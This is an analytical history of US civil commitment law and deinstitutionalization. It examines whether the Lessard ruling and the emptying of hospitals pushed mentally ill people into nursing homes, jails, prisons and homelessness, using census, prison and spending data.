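Treffert's main complaint was that people were dying because the law prevented anyone from treating them. *Dying with Their Rights On* (Treffert, 1974) opens with two young women, Rene and Angela, who stood for hours on a street corner near a Midwestern campus, staring at each other. The police took them in and asked the city's lawyers and prosecutors what to do. The lawyers answered that the police could legally hold only people who seemed obviously dangerous. About thirty hours after their release, the women set themselves on fire in a suicide pact, and Rene died.

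This happened in Michigan on November 10 and 11, 1971, less than two weeks after the police picked Lessard up and eleven months before the court ruled. It may be evidence against dangerousness standards in general, but *Lessard* did not cause it. When Treffert told the story again in 1999, he left out the date and the state, and wrote "some hours" instead of thirty.

Two of Treffert's other cases did come from Wisconsin after the ruling. A 49-year-old woman with anorexia refused psychiatric care, and a judge found that she was not in immediate danger. She went home and starved to death within three weeks. A 19-year-old student who had nearly died of an overdose denied that she was still suicidal, and lawyers told her family that she did not qualify for commitment. She left the hospital and killed herself the next day. Treffert also reported that a man in California had killed his wife, his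 children and himself after state law prevented a longer hospital stay. By 1999 he had collected more than 200 cases.

In *Living With Your Rights Off* (1977), the psychiatrist Hoffman asked who had made the decisions in these stories. Neither the family nor the doctors of the woman with anorexia went back to court during the three weeks she was dying. The student's family accepted a lawyer's opinion instead of asking a judge. In Michigan, the police consulted lawyers but no psychiatrist. Hoffman also doubted that commitment would have saved everyone, since patients kill themselves in hospitals and after leaving them.

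He had a point about the student, because an overdose is a recent attempt at serious harm and a judge might well have committed her. His argument is less persuasive about the woman with anorexia, because a judge had already applied the standard, and a rule about immediate harm is poorly suited to a danger that is grave but slow. If families don't seek a hearing because lawyers tell them the standard is too strict, that is also an effect of the standard, even when the lawyers have misread it.

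Hoffman then asked whether treatment would have helped. A group of psychiatrists who shared Treffert's view had followed 50 difficult patients for a year after a stay on a closed ward. They rated 28 percent as improved, 46 percent as little changed and 12 percent as worse, and lost track of the rest. The patients returned to the hospital about as often as they had before. There was no comparison group of similar patients who stayed out of the hospital, so these results don't show that the stay was useless. But they also don't support the assumption that commitment would usually have prevented a tragedy.

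Treffert resented hearing his cases dismissed as anecdotes, and pointed out that a court had drawn sweeping conclusions from *Lessard*, which was also a single case. But a single case can show what a law allows. Lessard's case showed that Wisconsin could hold a woman for weeks without a proper hearing, and the starved woman's case showed that the new rule could leave someone to die. Neither case shows how often such things happened. To judge whether the new law did more harm than the old one, we would need to know how many people went free and came to no harm, and how many of the dead would have died anyway. Treffert acknowledged that for every one of his cases there was probably a sane person whom a hospital had held for years.

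### Lessard after the ruling

Critics have also used Lessard's life as evidence. Kissinger, who interviewed her when she was 91, describes her as a minor celebrity in the years after the case. She spoke at other people's commitment hearings, and a public defender proposed her for an honorary law degree. Strangers wrote to blame her for the deaths of their children. She believed assassins were following her, and she slept on buses, under bushes and in trash bins behind the county's mental health complex. She ate garbage and caught pneumonia.

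According to National Review, the police arrested Lessard dozens of times, mostly for minor offenses, and hospitals admitted her briefly more than twenty times. The article estimates that this had cost the public at least $2 million by the time she died at 94, not counting her disability benefits. That is roughly $50,000 a year over four decades. Whether that was expensive depends on what long hospital stays would have cost and whether they would have made her well. Counties had committed her three times under the old law in the two years before October 1971, and she was still ill.

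The article blames the dangerousness standard for her short hospital stays. Yet it also reports that she repeatedly threatened to shoot members of a school board, which is a ground for commitment even under the 1972 ruling. In the mid-1990s she called Blondis from the county hospital because she wanted to be admitted for a few days' rest and a doctor had told her she did not seem dangerous enough. No court had required voluntary patients to be dangerous, and *Lessard* restricted only involuntary confinement. The standard may still have had an indirect influence, since Earley writes that many insurers came to use danger as the test for paying for voluntary care.

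Thomas Zander, a lawyer and psychologist who spent years defending patients in Wisconsin, told Kissinger that people with mental illness had a right to live as they wanted, "eccentricities and all," though he accepted that "we can't save everyone." He thought patients would stop trusting doctors who could lock them up, and that a patient who trusted a doctor or caseworker was more likely to mention thoughts of violence in time for someone to help. This is a reasonable case for offering better voluntary care, but such care does little for someone like Lessard, who told an interviewer in 2006 that she had never had any symptoms of schizophrenia.

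### How fast the hospitals emptied

More broadly, the critics charged that lawyers had emptied the hospitals. Rael Jean Isaac and Virginia Armat argued in *Madness in the Streets* (1990) that lawsuits made it impossible to admit, hold and treat people who needed care. The table, calculated from Mechanic and Rochefort's counts, shows how the state hospital census fell from 558,922 in 1955.

| Period | Census at the end | Fall in the period | Average fall per year |
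|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1960 | 535,540 | 23,382 | 0.9% |
| 1960–1965 | 475,202 | 60,338 | 2.4% |
| 1965–1970 | 337,619 | 137,583 | 6.6% |
| 1970–1975 | 193,436 | 144,183 | 10.5% |
| 1975–1980 | 132,164 | 61,272 | 7.3% |
| 1980–1985 | 109,939 | 22,225 | 3.6% |

The census stood at about 270,000 at the end of 1972, by the estimate given earlier. Nearly two thirds of the decline to 1985 had therefore happened before *Lessard* could have had any effect. The ruling and the laws modeled on it could account for at most the rest, unless something else was pushing the census up at the same time. The large generation born after the war may have been doing so, because it was reaching the age at which schizophrenia usually begins.

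The decline was fastest in the early 1970s and slowed after 1975, when dangerousness standards were becoming the norm. The record fall of 1974 came in the first year of Supplemental Security Income, but several states were also tightening their commitment laws around then, so the timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

The sociologist Gronfein instead compared states. He found that the census fell further in states that made more use of Medicaid, especially to pay nursing homes. He found no statistical relation between the decline and either the introduction of psychiatric drugs or the activity of community mental health centers. The result for the centers fits what is known about whom they treated. The result for drugs is weaker evidence, because the drugs reached every state within a few years, and comparing states can't detect a cause that affected all of them about equally.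 The correlation with Medicaid might also exist partly because some states were keen to shrink their hospitals and used whatever money was available.

States continued to differ after the Supreme Court set the same constitutional minimum for all of them. Between 1973 and 1983 the number of patients fell by more than 80 percent in one state and did not fall in three others. National court rulings evidently left states much choice.

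### Who left

The ages of the patients who left also suggest that money was a cause. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, the number of patients aged 65 and over fell by 56 percent between 1969 and 1974, from 135,322 to 59,685, while the number of younger patients fell by 39 percent. (The committee's totals are higher than those in the table but fell at about the same rate.) In the decade before 1972, elderly patients had left only slightly faster than everyone else. They began to leave much faster at about the time Medicaid started paying for intermediate care facilities, in 1971. Moving an old person from a hospital to a nursing home required no change in commitment law.

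Younger patients nevertheless made up 60 percent of the decline in those five years. Nursing homes took few of them, so the explanation must include boarding houses, disability payments, drugs and perhaps the law. The committee named Wisconsin, Illinois and California as leaders in reducing patient numbers. California and Wisconsin were also early to restrict commitment, which is some evidence that the law mattered, though the period began three years before *Lessard*.

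### What lawsuits over hospital conditions cost

The standards in *Wyatt v. Stickney* gave Alabama a new reason to discharge patients, but hospital costs were rising across the country. *In Defense of Deinstitutionalization* (Clarke, 1979) reports that state spending on mental hospitals rose from about $1.5 billion in 1965 to $4.3 billion in 1975, while the number of patients fell by more than half. Dividing spending by the number of patients gives roughly $3,200 per patient in 1965 and $22,200 in 1975, a sevenfold rise in a decade when consumer prices rose by about 70 percent.

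Clarke points out that most of the increase in spending came before the main *Wyatt* ruling in 1972. GAO's average of $11,250 per patient for fiscal 1971 supports this, since it was already more than three times the 1965 figure. Much of the rise had causes other than the ruling, because the hospitals had been so short of staff that they did not lay people off as patients left, patients no longer did unpaid work, and the remaining patients were more disabled.

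Clarke also used these figures to dispute that states had emptied the hospitals to save money, because they ended up spending more. That doesn't follow, because they would have spent more than $10 billion if they had kept all 475,000 patients of 1965 at the 1975 cost per patient. This comparison overstates the saving, since a fuller hospital would have spread its fixed costs over more people, but even a much smaller saving could be large. Clarke is more convincing on who began the policy. Early reformers had to work to persuade state budget offices that discharging patients would save anything.

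The lawsuits did add to the pressure. Mechanic and Rochefort cite the researcher Joseph Morrissey's view that states discharged and diverted patients partly to avoid the expensive improvements that courts and regulators were demanding. Greystone Park, a New Jersey hospital, went from more than 4,000 patients in 1970 to 1,100 by 1976. People who knew the hospital said it began to offer active treatment only then, largely because a court was supervising it and it had fewer patients.

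The historian David Rothman, who had served on the boards of two organizations that brought such cases, answered the critics in The American Prospect (1991). He observed that lawyers had also sued prisons over bad conditions, and had started earlier, yet the number of prisoners grew while the hospitals emptied. He concluded that state budget officials were responsible for moving the patients out. The comparison is strong evidence that suits over conditions do not empty institutions by themselves. It is less useful for judging *Lessard*, which changed the grounds for confining people. A comparable ruling for prisoners would have abolished most of the crimes for which people went to prison, and no court issued one.

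### Getting out and getting in

A commitment law can reduce the number of patients by forcing hospitals to discharge people or by keeping new people out. Nationally, admissions to state and county hospitals rose from 316,664 in 1965 to 384,511 in 1970, then fell to 376,156 in 1975. They were still 19 percent higher in 1975 than in 1965, while the census had fallen by 59 percent. Almost the whole decline up to 1975 therefore came from discharges, deaths and shorter stays. These counts do not support Morrissey's description of 1966 to 1975 as a time when hospitals were closing their front doors.

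The federal government stopped publishing admissions after 1975, but we can estimate them roughly from its count of inpatient episodes, which adds the patients present at the start of a year to those who enter during it. In 1975 it counted 598,993 episodes, and subtracting the roughly 217,000 patients already there leaves about 382,000 entries. In 1983 it counted 459,374 episodes, and subtracting about 123,000 patients leaves about 336,000 entries, a fall of only 12 percent from 1975.

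These totals could hide a larger effect of the law. They combine voluntary and involuntary patients, and they count someone who enters three times in a year as three admissions. As stays became shorter, more patients returned repeatedly, so the number of different people admitted may have fallen considerably more than 12 percent. The median stay dropped from about 41 days in 1970 to 23 in 1980. Limits on the length of commitments probably contributed, along with drugs and the cost of beds.

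The law therefore seems to have mattered more to people who first became ill after the mid-1970s than to the long-term patients of the 1950s, most of whom had left or died by then. Under the old rules a young man with schizophrenia might have spent decades in a hospital. Now he was more likely to have several short stays, or none if he refused help and threatened nobody.

Some people who could no longer be admitted by civil commitment entered through the criminal courts. Treffert found that three Wisconsin institutions received about 200 people a year for criminal observation before *Lessard* and 367 in 1977. Without figures from a state that kept its old law, we cannot tell how much of the increase the ruling caused. The increase of about 167 patients is also small compared with the 1,200 commitments that Milwaukee County alone had once granted in a year. But Treffert thought these patients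 were a small part of the total, because most mentally ill people arrested for minor offenses stayed in city and county jails.

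## From hospitals to nursing homes, jails and prisons, 1970 to 2026

When people who left state hospitals, or who would once have entered them, ended up in other institutions, researchers call it transinstitutionalization. Nobody disputes that many older people went to nursing homes. It is much harder to tell whether younger people went to jails and prisons, because much of the evidence shows only that hospital populations fell while jail and prison populations rose.

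### Nursing homes and boarding homes

*Deciphering Deinstitutionalization* (Rose, 1979) cites a federal survey that counted 607,400 nursing home residents with mental disabilities in 1969 and 899,500 in 1974. By then nursing homes received $4.2 billion of the $14.5 billion the country spent on direct care for mentally ill people, more than any other place of care.

As in the 1960s, discharges from state hospitals can explain only part of this increase of 292,100, because the state hospital census fell by about 153,000 in the same five years. The other residents probably came from their own homes or from general hospitals, or had disabilities that nobody had recorded in 1969.

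Later counts depend heavily on definitions. About 1.5 million people lived in nursing homes at the end of the 1980s, and Mechanic and Rochefort report that between 30 and 75 percent of them had a serious psychiatric disorder or dementia. That is 450,000 to 1.1 million people. Another 300,000 to 400,000 people with chronic mental illness lived in halfway houses, supervised apartments and board-and-care homes, which provide a room, meals and some supervision. That was about three times as many people as state hospitals held in 1985.

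Some of them were grim. Rose quotes Reich and Siegal, who described New York businessmen who refitted failing hotels and motels and took in anyone the state hospitals wanted to discharge. Many residents were on heavy doses of tranquilizers and spent the day in the lobby, rocking or staring at a blank television. Owners often evicted residents who got worse, even when the hospital would not take them back.

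In California, the researchers Lamb and Goertzel found that boarding homes were much like long-stay hospital wards. They attributed this partly to how owners were paid. An owner received a fixed sum for each resident and nothing extra for helping one become independent, so owners profited from keeping their homes full of quiet people. One large company ran 38 board-and-care homes in California and 25 elsewhere.

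Rose, who taught social work at Stony Brook in New York, concluded that deinstitutionalization had benefited the states but not the patients. By his estimate, New York saved about $9,000 a year on each patient it moved to an adult home. Yet in 1974 only 6.5 percent of New York's mental health budgets went to aftercare, and at Pilgrim State, the largest hospital, the share was 1.1 percent. A special prosecutor who investigated the homes called discharge without aftercare "a procedure for patient abandonment".

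The spending figures are the best part of Rose's case, because they show that little of the money followed the patients out of the hospital. His comparison of buildings is less convincing. He objected that more than half of the nursing home residents lived in homes with 100 or more beds, larger than the back wards of the hospitals. But a ward was only one part of a hospital, and the average state hospital had 1,311 beds in 1970. Much of his evidence on conditions came from people investigating abuse, who would naturally have gone to the worst homes. Mechanic and Rochefort are more hopeful about the older patients. They cite long-term studies in which the most severe symptoms of schizophrenia faded with age and many people adjusted reasonably well to life outside.

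### The claim that jails replaced hospitals

The psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey has argued for decades that the country put mentally ill people back in the jails from which nineteenth-century reformers had rescued them. More than half of the first 164 patients at the Worcester hospital in Massachusetts, which opened in 1833, came from jails, almshouses and houses of correction. *Out of the Shadows* (Torrey, 1997) compares recent jails with those of 1880, when a federal census tried to count every "insane" person in the country. The census found 91,959, of whom 41,083 lived at home, 40,942 in mental hospitals, 9,302 in almshouses and 397 in jails. Those 397 were 0.7 percent of all jail and prison inmates. From studies of the 1970s to 1990s, Torrey estimated that about 10 percent of inmates had schizophrenia, manic-depressive illness or severe depression, or about 159,000 people in 1995.

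The two percentages are not directly comparable. The census takers of 1880 counted people whom others regarded as insane, while many later researchers interviewed inmates with a psychiatric questionnaire. A 1992 survey of jail directors is a closer match. On average, they estimated that 7.2 percent of their inmates appeared to have a serious mental illness, with symptoms such as hallucinations or confused speech, though only 41 percent of jails replied. Their estimate is still ten times the share in 1880, so the increase was probably real.

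A shortage of hospital beds did not necessarily cause this. In 1880 the hospitals held about 82 patients for every 100,000 Americans, a quarter of the rate in 1955, but the jails held few mentally ill people. Nearly half of the mentally ill people counted that year lived at home. The country also locked up far fewer people overall, about 117 per 100,000, compared with about 600 in 1995. A confused man who annoyed his neighbors in 1880 was much less likely to go to jail, whether or not a hospital would take him.

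Torrey's own figures also show that jails and prisons can have replaced hospitals only in part. He calculated that about 763,000 more people would have been in psychiatric beds in 1994 if hospitals had held the same share of the population as in 1955. Even if all 159,000 mentally ill inmates were among those people, they would make up only about a fifth of them.

### Penrose's hypothesis

The idea that prisons and mental hospitals draw on the same people goes back to the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose. In 1939 he compared 18 European countries and found that those with more people in prison tended to have fewer in asylums. His finding, which became known as the Penrose hypothesis, suggests that every society has a fairly constant number of people it will not tolerate at large, so closing one kind of institution fills the other.

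American figures seem to fit. Henry Steadman, who had studied the Baxstrom patients, wrote *The Impact of State Mental Hospital Deinstitutionalization on United States Prison Populations* (1984) with Monahan and other colleagues. It reported that between 1968 and 1978 the number of state hospital patients fell from 399,000 to 147,000 while the number of state prisoners rose from 168,000 to 277,000. The correlation between the yearly figures was −0.87, close to the −1 of a perfect inverse relationship.

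A correlation like this proves very little. Two series that move steadily in opposite directions are always correlated, and the number of hospital patients would correlate about as well with the price of bread, which also rose in those years. The timing also doesn't fit a large movement of patients into prisons. Raphael and Stoll (2007) show in *Why Are So Many Americans in Prison?* that the imprisonment rate stayed near 110 per 100,000 from the 1920s to the mid-1970s. By 1975 the state hospitals had already lost 65 percent of their patients. If many of those patients had been going to prison, the imprisonment rate should have started rising in the 1960s, unless other prisoners were leaving just as fast.

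Comparisons across countries have not settled the matter either. *Psychiatric Hospital Bed Numbers and Prison Population Sizes in 26 European Countries* (Blüml, Waldhör and colleagues, 2015) tracked psychiatric beds and prison populations from 1993 to 2011. The number of beds fell in every country, while the prison population rose in 21 and fell in five. Ireland lost 75 percent of its beds and its prison population hardly changed, while Croatia lost 2 percent and its prison population doubled. On average, beds and prison populations moved in opposite directions within countries, with a correlation of −0.35, but the average relationship was indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for the year, national income, inequality and unemployment.

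They also cite a study of six South American countries since 1990 that supports Penrose's hypothesis even after similar adjustments. By contrast, *Criminalization Through Transinstitutionalization*, a 2018 review, describes an analysis of 158 countries which found that, among poorer countries, those with more psychiatric patients also had more prisoners. This may be because a government needs money to run either kind of institution. The review concludes that 80 years of research have neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis, and *How many psychiatric beds are needed*, published in 2025, also calls the findings inconclusive.

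### Former patients among the prisoners

A better test is whether the people in jail would once have been in a hospital. Marc Abramson, a psychiatrist who worked with the courts and jails of San Mateo County, California, was among the first to try it. According to Crisis Now, a site about mental health crisis care, he found a marked increase in the number of mentally ill people in jail in the year after the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act took effect. In 1972 he wrote that "mentally disordered persons are being increasingly subjected to arrest and criminal prosecution." This could happen because a police officer who could no longer get a hospital to hold a disturbed man could still arrest him for disorderly conduct.

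But Abramson was writing about one county over a short period, with no similar county under the old law for comparison, so his observation cannot show how much of the increase the act caused. In the title of his article, he called it only a "possible" side effect. *Criminal Prosecution of the Mentally Disordered*, a paper first presented in 1985, lists 13 publications suggesting that criminal courts were handling people who could no longer be committed under the new laws. According to the paper, nobody had established how often this happened.

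Steadman and his colleagues tried to measure the movement of former patients into state prisons. They drew random samples of men entering prison in six states in 1968 and 1978, and searched hospital records to see how many had ever been in a state mental hospital. They could not compare diagnoses, because nobody had reliably examined prisoners before the hospitals emptied. If former patients were moving into prisons, their share of prison admissions should have risen. The table also gives the number of former patients expected in 1978 if that share had stayed the same.

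| State | Former patients among men entering prison, 1968 | The same, 1978 | Expected number, 1978 | Estimated actual number, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 12.1% | 9.3% | 1,037 | 797 |
| California | 9.5% | 15.2% | 1,111 | 1,777 |
| Arizona | 3.9% | 2.2% | 69 | 39 |
| Texas | 0.3% | 8.4% | 35 | 1,004 |
| Iowa | 7.7% | 16.7% | 71 | 153 |
| Massachusetts | 12.5% | 9.0% | 194 | 139 |
| All six | 7.9% | 10.4% | 2,517 | 3,909 |

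The share rose in three states and fell in three, and Steadman and colleagues concluded that emptying the hospitals had added little to the prison population. Even in Texas, former patients could account for at most 16.5 percent of the growth in prison admissions.

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt disagreed, pointing out that in the six states together, the number of former patients entering prison was more than 50 percent higher than expected. His arithmetic is correct, but about 70 percent of the excess comes from Texas, and without Texas the excess falls to 17 percent. The Texas figure for 1968, 0.3 percent, is hard to believe, since it amounts to one man in a sample of about 300. Incomplete hospital records from that year could have produced much of the apparent jump.

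The pattern among the other states also counts against a simple transfer of patients from hospitals to prisons. Massachusetts cut its hospital population by 77 percent, more than any of the others, and the share of former patients among its new prisoners fell. Iowa cut its hospital population by only 15 percent, and the share more than doubled. But California fits Abramson's account, since it had restricted commitment and many more former patients entered its prisons than expected.

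The same study found a much clearer change inside the hospitals. The share of newly admitted male patients who had ever been arrested rose from 38 to 56 percent, and their average age fell from 39 to 33. Few of them had been in state prison, so Steadman and his colleagues suspected that many had spent time in local jails, which their study did not cover. The same people may have been going back and forth between short stays in jail and in the hospital.

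They also suggested that the connection might be indirect. Owners of cheap hotels might have evicted tenants to rent to former patients with government benefits, and the police might have arrested the evicted tenants. Deinstitutionalization would then have put people in jail who had never been patients, and a search of hospital records would miss them.

### How many extra inmates

In *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill to Growth* (2013), the economist Steven Raphael and the policy scholar Michael Stoll used population censuses, which cover prisons, jails and hospitals. They found no sign of a transfer from hospitals to prisons and jails between 1950 and 1980. They did find one between 1980 and 2000, and attributed 4 to 7 percent of the growth in incarceration to it.

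Raphael and Stoll (2016) describe the method in slides on the same study. They divided the population into groups by state, age, sex and race, such as white men in their late twenties in Ohio. For each census from 1950 to 1980, they calculated the share of each group in mental hospitals and the share in prison or jail. If patients were moving to prisons and jails, the groups that lost the most hospital patients should have gained the most inmates. They allowed for lasting differences between groups, so the result does not simply reflect young men going to prison more often than old women.

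After 1980 the census no longer separated hospital patients from prisoners. Raphael and Stoll therefore counted everyone in either group in 2000 as a prisoner. This made little difference because mental hospitals then held about 60,000 people, compared with about 2 million in prisons and jails. They assumed that all the hospital places of 1980 had disappeared by 2000, and found that the groups with the most patients in 1980 had the largest rises in incarceration. The effect was strongest for white men.

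The researchers also calculated the largest possible effect. The number of adults under 65 in prison or jail rose from 326 per 100,000 in 1980 to 1,309 in 2000. If every hospital place lost after 1980 had produced one more inmate, those losses would explain 129 per 100,000 of the rise, which is 13 percent of it, or 144,000 people. The researchers' actual estimates are between 40,000 and 72,000 people, or roughly one more inmate for every two to four hospital places lost.

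These numbers imply that the inmate population grew by about a million. By counts of everyone in jail or prison, the growth was nearer 1.5 million, and 4 to 7 percent of that would be 60,000 to 105,000 people. Either way, most of the growth had other causes. In their 2007 paper, Raphael and Stoll traced the growth mainly to sentencing, as courts sent a much larger share of arrested people to prison and prisoners served longer for the same offense. Rising crime explained at most a fifth of the increase.

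The effect looks much larger among mentally ill inmates than among all inmates. Raphael and Stoll estimated that 277,000 people in prisons and jails had a severe mental illness in 2000, about 14 percent of the total, and that between 14 and 26 percent of these 277,000 would have been in a hospital under the conditions of 1980. Hospital closures were therefore probably the reason many of the sickest inmates were in prison or jail, though they did not cause mass incarceration.

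The transfer might have begun only around 1980 for two reasons. First, hospitals tended to release older and less troublesome patients first, and such people rarely commit crimes. The people who would have filled the remaining places were younger, and Mechanic and Rochefort describe many of this generation as users of alcohol and drugs who did not accept that they were ill. Second, sentencing became much harsher just as this generation reached adulthood. A missing hospital bed may therefore have added little to the prison population in 1965, consistent with the finding of no transfer before 1980, but more in 1995, when the same conduct was more likely to end in a sentence. The later estimate could be too low because it counts only hospital places lost after 1980.

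It could also be too high. Raphael and Stoll point out that states short of money may have cut hospitals to pay for prisons, and that tougher sentencing may have sent people to prison who would otherwise have gone to a hospital. In either case, prison growth would have helped empty the hospitals, rather than the reverse.

The evidence fits best with the mentally ill people in jails and prisons being mostly a later generation than the patients who left the state hospitals. Many of them had never had a long hospital stay. The typical patient of 1955 was middle-aged or old and would have been an unlikely prisoner in 1990. Some recent writing still suggests that the same people moved from one institution to the other. Lain's *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions*, a law review article on mass incarceration, argues that severely ill patients left the state hospitals and "eventually made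 their way back to secure beds" in jails and prisons, which must be true of some of them.

### Adding hospitals and prisons together

Harcourt (2011), in *An Institutionalization Effect*, counted state and federal prisoners together with the residents of public and private mental hospitals, psychiatric wards, and institutions for people with intellectual disabilities. This combined rate stayed above 700 per 100,000 adults from 1936 to 1963, with a peak of 760 in 1955. It then fell steeply, and by 2001 the growth of prisons had brought it most of the way back. On this measure, the United States was already locking people up in large numbers before the 1970s, mostly in hospitals.

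Harcourt then used the combined rate to study homicide. It had puzzled criminologists that the growth of prisons seemed to reduce violent crime in the 1990s but not earlier. He compared the 50 states from 1934 to 2001, adjusting for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and factors such as the number of young people and police officers. An extra 100 people in institutions per 100,000 adults was associated with about 3.5 percent fewer homicides the following year, with a plausible range from almost no difference to nearly 7 percent. Neither the prison rate nor the hospital rate alone had a statistically reliable association with homicide.

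Harcourt emphasized that last contrast, but it is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated effects of hospitals and prisons separately were almost the same size as the combined effect, only less precise. Adding hospitals and prisons together gave him a measure that varied more, which made the estimate more precise. The effect is also too small to explain much of the rise in homicide. In 1955 mental institutions held 620 of every 100,000 adults. Even if the country had released all of them, Harcourt's estimate would predict a rise in homicide of only about 25 percent, but the rate more than doubled between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s.

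The main objection to the combined rate is that it treats all inmates alike. Many state hospital residents were old, and many were women, while 96 percent of prisoners were men, mostly young. In the six states Steadman studied, 82 percent of the men entering hospitals in 1968 were white, compared with 58 percent of those entering prisons. An old woman with dementia and a 22-year-old man convicted of robbery each add one to the total, although confining her would prevent almost no violence. The groups that filled the prisons after 1980 had never been hospitalized at a similar rate. Among Black men, incarceration rose by between 2,100 and 8,800 per 100,000, depending on age, while no age group had more than 488 per 100,000 in mental hospitals in 1980.

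Harcourt's explanation partly answers the objection because it does not require the patients to have been violent. People with mental illness are much more likely than others to be victims of violent crime, and people with criminal records are often victims too. Hospitals may have reduced homicide by confining people who might otherwise have been killed. But he offered this only as a cautious guess, and even if it is right, it is a poor reason to confine people who have harmed nobody.

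### Fewer beds and longer waits

The state hospitals kept shrinking after 1985. By Torrey's count they held 71,619 patients in 1994, or about 28 per 100,000 people, compared with 340 per 100,000 in 1955. Since 1990 the numbers of prisoners, places in supported housing, and beds for forensic patients (people whom criminal courts send to hospital) have risen in many countries. *How many psychiatric beds are needed* raises the possibility that in some countries the total number of people in institutions has grown, and that people have not just moved from one kind of institution to another.

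People with serious mental illness are still overrepresented in the US criminal justice system, partly because homelessness exposes them to arrest for trespassing and loitering, according to the R Street Institute's October 2026 policy study, *Examining Serious Mental Illness in Healthcare and Criminal Justice Systems*. Courts can take illness into account, but they use the procedures for doing so to decide a legal question, and the illness may go untreated.

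Competence to stand trial is the legal issue that most often connects jails with state hospitals. A court may not try a defendant who cannot understand the case or help a lawyer with the defense. If the judge finds someone incompetent, the case stops and the court orders treatment to restore competence, usually in a state hospital. When the hospital has no free bed, the defendant often waits in jail. He cannot plead guilty or go to trial in the meantime, so someone charged with trespassing may wait longer for treatment than he would have served if convicted. Once he is fit for trial, treatment may end and he may return to the same jail.

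A small shortage of beds can cause long waits. Suppose a hospital reserves 100 beds for these defendants and each stays 100 days. It can admit one person a day, or 365 a year. If the courts send 400 a year, the waiting list grows by 35 a year. After two years, 70 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait in jail about 70 days for a bed.

The hospital could give these defendants ten beds that it now uses for civil patients. It could then admit about 400 defendants a year, enough to stop the list from growing but not to shorten it. If civil patients stay 30 days on average, those ten beds now serve about 120 of them a year. If 30 percent of the patients who lose their place were arrested and found incompetent to stand trial, the list would grow as fast as before. Cutting the defendants' average stay from 100 days to 90 would free about as much room without turning anyone away, provided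 that the shorter treatment still made them fit for trial.

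## Homelessness among people with serious mental illness, 1980 to 2026

In a May 1989 letter to the *New York Times* about the disturbed people living on New York's streets, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wondered whether President Kennedy would have signed the Community Mental Health Centers Act had he foreseen them, as Mechanic and Rochefort recount. By then, many people believed that emptying the state hospitals had caused mass homelessness. The R Street Institute made a milder version of this claim in October 2026, writing that the promised community care had never fully appeared and that people with serious mental illness have higher rates of homelessness.

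### The discharged patients

Most of the rise in homelessness came too late to be explained simply by the emptying of state hospitals. By the end of 1980, 95 percent of the decline in the hospital census through 1985 had already happened. The size of the rise in homelessness is uncertain because nobody had counted homeless people nationally. In 1984 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) estimated that 250,000 to 350,000 people were homeless, while activists claimed two or three million. The sociologist Christopher Jencks reworked the surveys of the period in *The Homeless* (1994) and concluded that the number had grown from somewhat over 100,000 in 1980 to about 400,000 in the late 1980s. The hospital census fell by only 22,000 between 1980 and 1985. Even if that many patients had gone straight to the streets, they would have made up less than a tenth of the increase.

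Some patients who left earlier surely became homeless later, for instance when a boarding home closed or a parent died. But homeless adults in the 1980s were in their thirties on average, and a man who was 35 in 1985 had been five years old when the hospitals were fullest, in 1955.

### People who never had a long stay

Richard Lamb, who had studied California's boarding homes, led the American Psychiatric Association task force that published *The Homeless Mentally Ill* in 1984. The task force blamed the way the country had carried out deinstitutionalization, not the policy itself. A state hospital had provided food, shelter, medicine and supervision in one place. Outside, patients had to get them from separate agencies, which severe mental illness makes difficult. Lamb was especially worried about younger people who had fallen ill after long hospital stays had become uncommon. The task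 force wanted supervised housing, someone responsible for each patient's care, and easier involuntary treatment for people too ill to accept help.

This version of the claim is stronger because it can be true even if no long-stay patient went from the hospital to the street. By 1980 most patients stayed in a state hospital for only a few weeks. That might be long enough to end an episode of psychosis, but patients then needed somewhere to live, and they might have lost their last room because of how they behaved while ill.

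If the state hospitals had held the same share of the population in 1985 as in 1975, they would have had about 213,000 patients instead of 110,000, a difference of 103,000. Surveys of the time suggested that about a third of homeless people had a serious mental illness, or about 133,000 of Jencks's 400,000. By this rough calculation, the missing hospital places could account for a large part of homelessness among mentally ill people, but for at most about a quarter of all homelessness. The real contribution must have been smaller, since many of the 103,000 would have been living with relatives, in group homes and nursing homes, or in jail.

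Jencks also thought the timing of deinstitutionalization mattered. He described it as a series of policies, each of which sent patients to a different place. He thought the policies before 1975, which relied on drugs, nursing homes and federal disability income, had worked fairly well. After 1975, he argued, courts made it harder to hold people who refused care, and states short of money discharged patients who had nowhere to go. His view of the early years is generous, given what investigators found in New York's adult homes, but he was explaining homelessness, and people living in bad boarding homes were still housed.

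The ages of homeless people today are consistent with this argument. *Five Key Facts About People Experiencing Homelessness* (2025), a brief from the health policy organization KFF, cites research showing that people born between 1955 and 1965 have been overrepresented among single adults in shelters for decades. They reached the age at which schizophrenia usually begins just as long hospital stays were disappearing. But they also faced crowded job and apartment markets, which would have hurt healthy people in the group too.

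### Cheap rooms and disability checks

Many former patients had lived in single-room occupancy hotels, which rented small furnished rooms, usually with a shared bathroom, by the day or week. These hotels suited people with mental illness because a tenant needed no deposit or references and neighbors put up with odd behavior. The housing analyst Cushing Dolbeare estimated that the country lost about a million such rooms between 1970 and the mid-1980s. Cities cleared some of the hotels for redevelopment, and owners converted others into apartments. Some closed because demand fell, but Jencks pointed out that building codes kept anyone from replacing them when demand returned.

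Some people also lost the income that had paid for a room. In 1980 Congress ordered regular reviews of people on disability benefits, and in 1981 the Reagan administration started the reviews early and pursued them aggressively. By 1984 the Social Security Administration had told nearly half a million people that their benefits would stop. People with mental disabilities were about a ninth of beneficiaries but over a quarter of those who lost benefits, or more than 120,000 people. Someone with schizophrenia may look fit for simple work during a short examination, and may be less able than most to answer an official letter or file an appeal. About 200,000 people, including those with other disabilities, won their benefits back on appeal. In 1984 Congress barred the agency from ending benefits without evidence that a person's condition had improved.

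The terminations coincided closely with the start of the rise in homelessness, and they fit Mechanic and Rochefort's view that welfare cuts in the 1980s produced homelessness among people with mental illness. They cannot explain why the numbers kept growing after 1984. Jencks attributed part of the later growth to crack cocaine, which spread in the mid-1980s. In 1991, a New York commission had single adults in the city's general shelters tested anonymously, and about two thirds tested positive for cocaine. Some of them may have started using it after they became homeless.

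### Rents and the differences between cities

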